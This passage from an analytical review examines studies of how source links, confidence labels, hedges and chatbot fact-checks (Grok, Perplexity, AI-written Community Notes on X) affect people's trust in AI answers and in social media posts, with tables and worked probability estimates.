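Google's own mistakes provided a more natural example. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, its AI recommended tax cuts and more government spending, which are measures against *deflation*. Links clearly raised trust in this answer, although the title of one linked article, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", was enough to reveal the error.

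### What the colours and ratings did

Li and Aral's abstract says that highlighting reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low". Their results support a narrower conclusion. No group saw green marks alone. People in the highlighting group saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and orange alone lowered trust by 0.34 points more than the two colours together. The group's average of −0.16 covers both versions. If people saw them about equally often, then

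$$\text{both colours} \approx -0.16 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.34) = +0.01, \qquad \text{orange only} \approx -0.16 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.34) = -0.33$$

By this estimate, orange marks alone account for the whole drop, and adding green marks roughly cancels it. The estimate is rough because it depends on how often each version appeared, but it provides no evidence that a sign of high confidence makes people trust an answer less.

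The researchers put green on statements with a valid source and orange on claims that other evidence online contradicted, and they explained the colours to participants in similar terms, so the marks did not show the model's confidence. It is sensible to trust an answer less when several of its claims conflict with other evidence. But people also spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers, which is less encouraging. Although red marks prompted people to ask follow-up questions in the shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, Li and Aral's participants had no chatbot to ask and, in this group, no links to open.

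Ratings from other users also had more effect than the table suggests. The percentages were random numbers, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. Low ratings reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, and the average effect was near zero because the two moved trust in opposite directions. Real ratings can be informative. Johansson and colleagues describe a study in which 984 people rated the trustworthiness of news sources, and their combined ratings identified misinformation sources well. But readers can't easily tell whether a rating is good, and Li and Aral's participants responded even to random ones.

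Of these additions, the explanation is the most like an information panel. It had no average effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. This makes sense because the text described how Google's system reduces errors as well as stating that it makes them.

### Sources that can expose a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested whether source links help people reject an AI's errors, which trust ratings can't show. In the study, 308 Americans answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

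| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Sources on their own made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, while explanations made them follow both more often.

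Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some of that gap may reflect the particular questions, since there were only three such answers.

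The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and they mostly contained accurate information, but people opened at least one only 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who saw sources but left them closed and 20% when there were no sources. Opening a source was useful, though most people who did so still gave the wrong answer, and some of the gap may come from differences between people who check and people who don't.

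Although links helped some people catch errors, they also made people who were wrong more confident and less inclined to look further. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

### Who decides to check

In the companion study to the Theta experiment, participants talked through their thinking while a researcher watched, and they opened sources 64% of the time. People evidently can check sources when they feel they should. Yazan and colleagues tried to find out when people check without that pressure.

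The study's 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot that gave the right answer to three. The chatbot's answers always included working links. Participants could also use a web search button, other AI tools or any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Participants still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, even though they had everything they needed to check them. Whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked every time, often because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never felt the need. Similarly, 61% of participants in the Theta experiment opened no sources, while 15% opened at least one every time they could. A friendlier version of Yazan's chatbot, which used emojis and emotional language, also led people to agree more with its wrong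 answers.

Excluding AI tools, the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the pages people visited. People who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, while those who used ordinary web pages did not. This does not show that a second chatbot is generally a better check than a search engine, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong answer options from common misleading search results. People also chose where to look, so those who consulted another AI may have differed in other ways.

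Better links won't help much if people never check anything. Even a careful user couldn't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. An assistant would help more by directing attention to the few claims that matter most to the user's decision.

### A link that supports the answer

An information panel beside a doubtful social media post can look almost identical to a citation in a chatbot's answer, but the panel directs readers to someone else's account, while the citation presents another page as support for the sentence next to it. If readers ignore the panel, the post is roughly as convincing as it was before. A citation makes the sentence look better supported even to readers who ignore the link.

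Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources help by making an answer easier to check. Only people who open the sources, or learn something from their titles or addresses, get that benefit, but the answer looks supported to everyone. Whether links reduce belief in errors therefore depends on how many people use them.

Suppose 70 readers in 100 would accept a wrong answer without links. Suppose also that links raise acceptance to 75% among readers who leave them closed, and lower it to 35% among those who open one. If a share *o* of readers open a link, acceptance falls overall when

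$$35\,o + 75\,(1-o) < 70, \qquad \text{so} \qquad o > \frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%$$

With these invented numbers, links do more good than harm once one reader in eight opens them. If the linked page is irrelevant or repeats the error, opening it helps less, so more readers would have to open the links. The least certain assumption is that links make readers who leave them closed follow wrong answers more often. Li and Aral found that links raised trust, and the Theta experiment found that they raised confidence. But people who left Theta's sources closed did not follow its wrong answers more often than people who had no sources.

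Designers can make a citation work more like an information panel. An assistant could quote the passage it relies on, so that readers can compare it with the answer without leaving the page. Where a credible source disagrees, the assistant could also link to it and explain the disagreement. The paper on the Theta experiment suggests placing sources above explanations, because a good explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources. Software can check for dead links before the answer appears, which removes one kind of false support without extra work for the user.

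### Where an interruption is worth its cost

An interstitial over every chatbot answer would make little sense, because most answers are right and users would soon start ignoring the warnings. A fixed delay would have similar drawbacks. Some of the students in Kaiser's study already distrusted browser warnings because of earlier false alarms, and one said they would probably turn off the disinformation warning if it appeared often.

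Making people think before they accept advice has a better record, but the results are mixed. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", steps that require people to engage with a problem before they rely on an AI's suggestion. The paper's title reports that such steps can reduce overreliance. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, however, leaving people to work out the answer made them much less likely to use good advice.

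Interruptions are easier to justify just before an action that is hard to undo. Many assistants can now send messages, buy things or delete files. Like sharing a post, these actions happen at a definite moment and can affect other people. A confirmation screen at that moment does not interrupt the rest of the conversation.

Its value depends on how often the assistant is right. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are right, *w* the share of wrong actions that the screen stops, and *r* the share of right actions that people abandon because of it. If a wrong action does harm *H* and abandoning a right one costs *L*, the screen is worthwhile, ignoring the time it takes, when

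$$(1-p)\,w\,H > p\,r\,L$$

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and the warning screen stops 40% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. In 1,000 actions, the screen prevents 20 mistakes and blocks about 48 correct actions. It is worth having only if a mistake does at least 2.4 times as much harm as abandoning a correct action. That is easily true of a payment to the wrong account, because the user can repeat an abandoned payment a minute later, but probably not of a bad restaurant suggestion.

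Kaiser's results also matter for what a warning should show. If people turn back mainly because the warning interrupts them, they will turn back from good actions as readily as from bad ones. To tell the two apart, they need specific details that they can compare in a few seconds without opening a link, such as the recipient, the amount and their original request.

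## AI assistants as fact-checkers of other people's posts

When an AI assistant checks someone else's post, it writes the verdict but not the claim. This case falls between a fact-checker's label and a chatbot's warning about its own answer, so it shows what changes when a machine does the checking but isn't judging its own text.

An early experiment with an old model was discouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines to 1,548 Americans in March 2023. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 under each one, and a third could reveal the answer by clicking a button. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into three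 kinds of verdict:

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every answer than among people who saw none (confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). It hardly changed among people who could click a button to see an answer, and neither group became better at choosing what to share.

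A year later, at reviewers' request, DeVerna and colleagues showed another 611 people fact-checks of the same headlines written by humans. These raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing. Most of the gain in belief discernment came from true headlines. Belief in them rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. Every human fact-check opened with a definite, correct verdict, so all 20 true headlines were labeled true, whereas ChatGPT labeled only three of them true. The comparison is more informative about the value of correct, definite verdicts than about whether people prefer human checkers.

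### How "unsure" can work as an endorsement

ChatGPT's effect on belief depended on its verdict. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.8.

The second result looks odd, but a sensible reader could react this way for the same reason that a missing label can make a post more believable. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones. Since half of all the headlines were true, Bayes' rule gives

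$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsure}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.5}{0.65 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.87$$

Participants did not know these rates, but they saw ChatGPT reject 22 of the 40 headlines. They could reasonably conclude that a headline it didn't reject was probably true. That conclusion was right for 13 of the 15 "unsure" headlines.

This explanation predicts that "unsure" should also have raised belief in the 13 true headlines, but the study reports no clear increase there. The result for false headlines rests on only two headlines, so it may reflect something peculiar to those stories. Some readers may also have read mild support into ChatGPT's wording, because its uncertain answers often opened with "It is possible that" before stating that it had no information.

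A later study found that doubt had the opposite effect on false headlines. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot was built on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Its first reply began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The table gives the average change in trust.

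| Headline | Verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

"Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments. One likely reason is that the chatbot rated 80% to 91% of true headlines "True", depending on the version and the experiment, so a headline without that verdict looked suspicious. Headlines without a "TRUE" stamp looked suspicious in much the same way in the second study by Pennycook and colleagues. Suppose a checker is unsure about 5% of true headlines and 10% of false ones. If half of all headlines are true, only a third of those marked "unsure" are true. Whether "unsure" is evidence for or against a claim depends on which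 claims usually get that verdict, and readers can't know this unless the checker tells them.

He and colleagues found that a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a right one raised it. Based on the figures from their first experiment, a chatbot that is right about nine true headlines in ten and calls the tenth false would raise trust by 0.74 points on average. One that is right about six in ten would raise it by only 0.17. Participants resisted wrong verdicts better when the headline was false, perhaps because they already had doubts about it.

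These are changes between two ratings by the same person. No control group rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so part of each change may come from thinking about the headline again or guessing what the researchers wanted.

Readers might catch more of a checker's mistakes if they looked at its evidence. In *Show Me the Evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how certain an AI fact-checker was, how it explained itself and whether it was right. Participants could easily inspect the evidence, and they relied on it in every condition. This is more encouraging than the Theta experiment, where people opened a source only 26% of the time. But people who use the evidence may still miss errors. In the study by He and colleagues, the chatbot showed a summary of each source when people pointed at the citation, and its wrong verdicts still changed their minds.

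### Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, people can get a fact-check by tagging a chatbot in a reply. Most tag Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and some tag Perplexity, an AI search engine. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-check requests from February to September 2025. Their figures differ between versions of the paper, with 1,671,841 requests in the February version and 1,555,275 in the latest, from September 2026, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*.

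Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts for the latest version. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was much wider in the February version, which used 100 posts: Grok matched a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In that version, Grok also agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried the model directly than when it replied on X.

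Many posts mix accurate facts with a misleading slant, and professionals disagree about them too, so a match rate of 57.9% does not mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42.1%. The near-tie also doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional, because three fact-checkers with different blind spots can correct each other, whereas Grok may repeat its error. Asking a different model can help, but the two may disagree. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other false.

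In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in the February version, these fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. Among users who ask for fact-checks, Republicans favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity.

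A fact-checker's political slant seems to matter less than its name. He and colleagues built one chatbot that searched left-leaning outlets and argued from a left-leaning perspective, and another that did the same on the right. Given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Most people recognised the slant, yet both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines about equally well, whatever the reader's politics. A mismatch between the chatbot's politics and the reader's mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side, where a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one. Neither chatbot had a famous name, but Grok does, and people may be reacting to what they think of Musk as much as to its answer.

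Republicans do respond to some automated fact-checks. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed Republicans fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with the false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. The effects were small. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, or about 3%, compared with a 24.7% reduction in willingness to share in Martel and Rand's pooled experiments. Some of the gap may be because Hegemann's participants reacted to posts in a simulated feed instead of answering a question about each one.

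*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. About 18% of the requests were for verification, and 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once. Because so few people see its replies, Grok is unlikely to slow a post's spread as much as a Community Note can.

People who choose to look at a fact-check may also differ from those who don't. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. People who opened one were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They had probably opened fact-checks for headlines they already believed, and then kept their opinion. The fact-checks themselves probably did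 not cause the difference, since showing them to everyone had no such effect.

### Posts that people doubt and that are true

Fact-checkers mostly look for false claims, while Grok has to answer whatever people ask. To find out what people ask about, Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of certain requests to Grok, such as "is this true", from January and February 2026. They linked these requests to X's public data on Community Notes. Leaving out replies and deleted posts, people had questioned 29,294 posts. Grok called 19,042 of these true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". The other systems for checking claims produce far fewer:

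| Verdicts | Share that were "true" or "not misleading" |
|---|---|
| Grok's true or false verdicts on the questioned posts | 51.4% |
| Community Notes that volunteers wrote on those posts | 27.3% |
| Community Notes displayed on those posts | 0% |
| Articles by 39 professional fact-checking organisations | 8.0% |

The figure is zero because of a rule in X's code. Volunteers can classify a post as "not misleading" and write a note explaining why, but the code keeps such a note from appearing under the post, however well people rate it. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 of these notes on the questioned posts, and people rated them "helpful" more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6% versus 50.0%).

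The 51.4% depends on Grok's judgement. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Treating Perplexity's judgements as correct changes the share of true posts to 50.2%. Both chatbots could make the same mistakes, but they would have to be badly wrong for true posts to be rare among those that people question. Removing requests that were jokes or jibes raised the share slightly, to 53.2%.

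These data also show how little a missing note reveals. Only 3.3% of all the questioned posts carried a displayed note. Among those with a verdict from Grok, a note appeared on 7.0% of the posts it called false and 1.6% of those it called true. Treating Grok's verdicts as correct, the chance that a post without a note is true is

$$\frac{0.514 \times 0.984}{0.514 \times 0.984 + 0.486 \times 0.930} \approx 0.53$$

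Before checking for a note, a reader should put the chance that a post is accurate at 51%. Learning that there is no note should raise that estimate by less than two percentage points, so it is a large mistake to take the absence of a note as a sign that the post has been checked and found accurate.

Wack and Warren argue that X should test displaying notes that confirm a post, under the same standards as other notes. The experiments on belief support this proposal. The human fact-checks in the study by DeVerna's group helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines. A correct "True" verdict from GPT-5.1 changed trust slightly more than a correct "False" verdict did.

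However, such notes would be too rare to do much about the implied truth effect. Volunteers wrote confirming notes on 1,557 of the questioned posts. Even if X displayed one on every such post, the notes would cover only 5.3% of the total and help only the people who read those posts.

X stopped considering confirming notes for display in March 2022. It said people often rated them unhelpful because the post didn't need a note. The 2022 ratings fit that explanation poorly. People gave that reason in 11.2% of unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that flagged a post. X says it plans to allow confirming notes eventually.

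A better reason for caution is that a post can be accurate and still mislead. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true, 37.4% added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the information was old, without disputing the central claim. An assistant that called those posts "true" without saying more would have endorsed the misleading impression as well as the facts.

### AI-written notes and the people who rate them

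AI can also write Community Notes for human raters to accept or reject. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed this arrangement before X adopted it. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field trial that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people had written another 1,332 notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 users rated the notes, and X marked the AI notes as AI-written.

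X's estimate of each rater's viewpoint closely tracks political leaning. Li and Bakker used it to compare how different groups rated the notes, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Their statistical model implies these average ratings:

| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

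Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better than human notes across the political spectrum. The advantage is clear among left-leaning and neutral raters, but among right-leaning raters it is only about 0.01, small enough to be due to chance. Another version of their model, which places raters on a continuous political scale, implies that raters far enough to the right preferred human notes. It implies the same for raters on the left, but only for those further from the center.

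The AI notes' advantage was also smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of those comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters' reasons suggest that the AI notes' advantage came from style and sourcing. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and complained less often that they were argumentative or biased. But when they rated a note unfavourably, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They were also more likely to object that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% and 25.7%), often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

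X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, even though the AI notes had better ratings. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have asked for a note, so people had usually written theirs first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the scoring formula moves the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

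R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes, which seems to contradict Li and Bakker's trial. Much of the difference probably comes from which posts the AI writers were offered. Human notes in the trial also reached 18.0%, about twice the rate for human notes in general, so any note on those posts seems to have a better chance of being displayed. A comparison across all posts therefore overstates how well AI writers perform. The trial's raw display rates have the opposite bias, because the AI notes arrived late.

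Requiring human approval does not stop every bad note from spreading, whether a person or an AI wrote it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

### What carries over, and what newer models change

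The main findings about how readers respond to labels also hold when a machine does the checking. A definite verdict changes belief in the claim it addresses, usually on both sides of politics, and a wrong verdict on a true claim does harm, as wrong labels from other sources do. Readers also draw conclusions when a post has no verdict. The biggest change is in the supply of fact-checks. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically replied within a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Readers no longer have to guess whether an unlabelled post is true, but only if they ask about it.

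Newer models have fixed the most obvious fault seen in the 2023 experiment, the failure to recognise true headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 15% of them, while the GPT-5.1 chatbots recognised at least 80%. The headlines were different, and web search accounts for some of the improvement, since the older model had no information about events after its training. A test with only false claims would not have shown this improvement, because a chatbot that rejected every claim would pass it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) put 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to current chatbots and search engines, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. That is good news about propaganda, but it doesn't show how well the chatbots recognise true claims.

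AI assistants still need good evidence to fact-check reliably. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Reasoning and web search were not enough to make the models reliable. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* adds that results could be worse on breaking news, because most of the claims predated the test.

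Much of that evidence comes from human fact-checkers. He and colleagues told their chatbots to cite sites such as Snopes where possible, which helped the chatbots reach correct verdicts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles debunking them. After its article on fake images of Earth came out, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

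AI checkers could therefore weaken the human fact-checking they depend on if people stop doing it. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, a study by Zhou and Hou found that requests for Community Notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. This does not prove that Grok caused the fall. Human notes are also becoming less independent of AI. In Li and Bakker's trial, 2.6% of them cited Grok.

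## When an assistant rates, withholds or retracts its own answer

An assistant that doubts something in its own answer has more choices than a platform that doubts a post. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and the model's best guess is 1974. The assistant can:

- give the date and rate the answer, for instance with "Confidence: low"
- hedge in words, as in "I think it opened in 1974, but I'm not sure"
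- leave the date out, or make it vaguer ("in the 1970s")
- decline to answer
- give the date and retract it later, if a further check contradicts it

When an assistant rates or hedges its answer, the user still sees the date and can look it up. Omitting the date or declining to answer avoids a possible error but also withholds a guess that may have been right. All of these choices depend on the assistant recognising that it may be wrong.

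### Confidence labels on a whole answer

*When Should I Trust This?* tested several confidence indicators in June 2025 on 5,151 Americans who used chatbots at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right. The wrong ones recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers compared six versions of the screenshot:

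- no indicator
- a small label under the answer, saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. In the same comparison, they rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The stated confidence therefore affected people about as much as the truth did, and the study found no sign that its effect depended on whether the answer was right. If the two effects simply add up, the averages imply roughly these ratings:

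| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

People would rate a wrong answer with high confidence about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. Even if the indicator were always correct, they would still rate wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

The six versions differed little in average ratings, and no two differed clearly in perceived accuracy. Each average for a confidence indicator combines people who saw "high" with people who saw "low", so people may still have responded to the indicators. People gave slightly lower trust ratings with percentages than with plain labels, although most people interviewed beforehand had preferred percentages. Perhaps people find "85%" less reassuring than "high" and "30%" more alarming than "low".

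The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust no longer differed between indicators, but it rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. An indicator is only an estimate of whether an answer is right, so it adds little once people know. Outside an experiment people seldom find out, so the ratings participants gave before they were told are the better guide to everyday use. But participants did not have to act on the answer or check it, so these ratings don't show how an indicator would affect a decision.

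### What readers take confidence to mean

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, disagreed about what a confidence percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

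The number of errors a reader should expect depends on what a confidence rating measures. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and carries the label "80% confident". If 80% is the chance that every claim is right, about four in five such answers should contain no errors. If it is the share of claims that are accurate, this answer contains two errors. If it measures agreement with a source, the reader still doesn't know whether the source is right. A developer could reduce the confusion by writing "about 8 in 10 answers with this rating are correct", if that is true.

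Words such as "possible" are even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but they can suggest a precision that the model doesn't have. People generally prefer to receive uncertainty in numbers, even though they prefer to express it in words.

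Readers also infer confidence from features that have nothing to do with accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, especially when its explanations were longer. Matching the style of the explanation to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap. Many assistants now display some of their reasoning. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study of 68 people, expressions of certainty in that reasoning increased trust and made people more confident in their decisions.

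An assistant that doesn't hedge usually sounds confident, and training has tended to discourage hedging. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, scored plain statements higher than hedged ones, apparently because they were trained on the preferences of human judges who disliked uncertainty. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

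### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Researchers disagree about whether hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them trust all answers less. They even interpret the same experiment differently. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, an assistant used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Do and Geyer say the phrases reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say they lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

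Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment helps explain why hedging might do either. It used recordings of a puzzle task. In each, a person who could see the target pattern told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. Descriptions such as "the pink piece" often fitted several pieces, and the model picked the right one only 36% of the time in the recordings chosen for the experiment. The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the human partner's role, read the model's messages and decide whether to accept each move.

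| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The two sets of hedges differed only in where they appeared. Both used the same wording, in the AI's own voice, and made it sound about equally unsure. When the researchers put hedges only on wrong moves, people did about as well as those who could see the board. When the model's own uncertainty determined the placement, people were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the accurate hedges, and no better than with descriptions alone.

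Misplaced hedges did the most damage on right moves. People accepted 87% of these moves without a hedge and 49% with one. They accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model failed to hedge, compared with 56% when no message had hedges. An implied truth effect would produce such an increase, but the difference is small and could easily be due to chance. When hedges were accurately placed, people accepted fewer unhedged wrong moves than they did without any hedges (37% against 51%), so seeing some hedges may also make people more suspicious of other messages.

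On the moves in this experiment, the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right from wrong. Of its hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but 64% of all the moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done nearly as well. The experiment therefore shows the effect of uninformative hedges, and a model whose confidence better predicted its errors could produce better results.

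The description alone, which expressed no doubt, also helped a good deal. It showed people exactly which piece the AI had chosen, so they could compare it with the one they had meant. An assistant can similarly state how it understood a request, even when it doesn't realize it has misunderstood.

### How well models recognise their own errors

Two separate properties determine whether a model's confidence ratings are useful. A model is well calibrated if its ratings match its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. It discriminates well if it rates right answers higher than wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and rates every answer at 80% is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all, so users learn no more about a particular answer from its rating than from a standing disclaimer.

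Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling a model's stated confidence, but rescaling that keeps the ratings in the same order cannot improve discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' stated confidence missed their actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. Rescaling it using a separate set of questions cut the error to about three points or less. The models' discrimination was only 0.53 to 0.60 on the scale that Tan and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. Confidence calculated from token probabilities scored 0.63 to 0.75.

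Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that the confidence reported by two recent models distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions and had each model report its confidence with its answer. On the same measure, Claude scored 0.94 and DeepSeek 0.96. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about five points for Claude and three for DeepSeek.

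This is encouraging, but Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so the scores are imprecise. Trivia may also be an easy test, because a model can do well by recognising which facts are obscure. When DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about people's lives, its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted, though there were only five of the latter. A reader would probably not see 83% beside a false claim as a warning.

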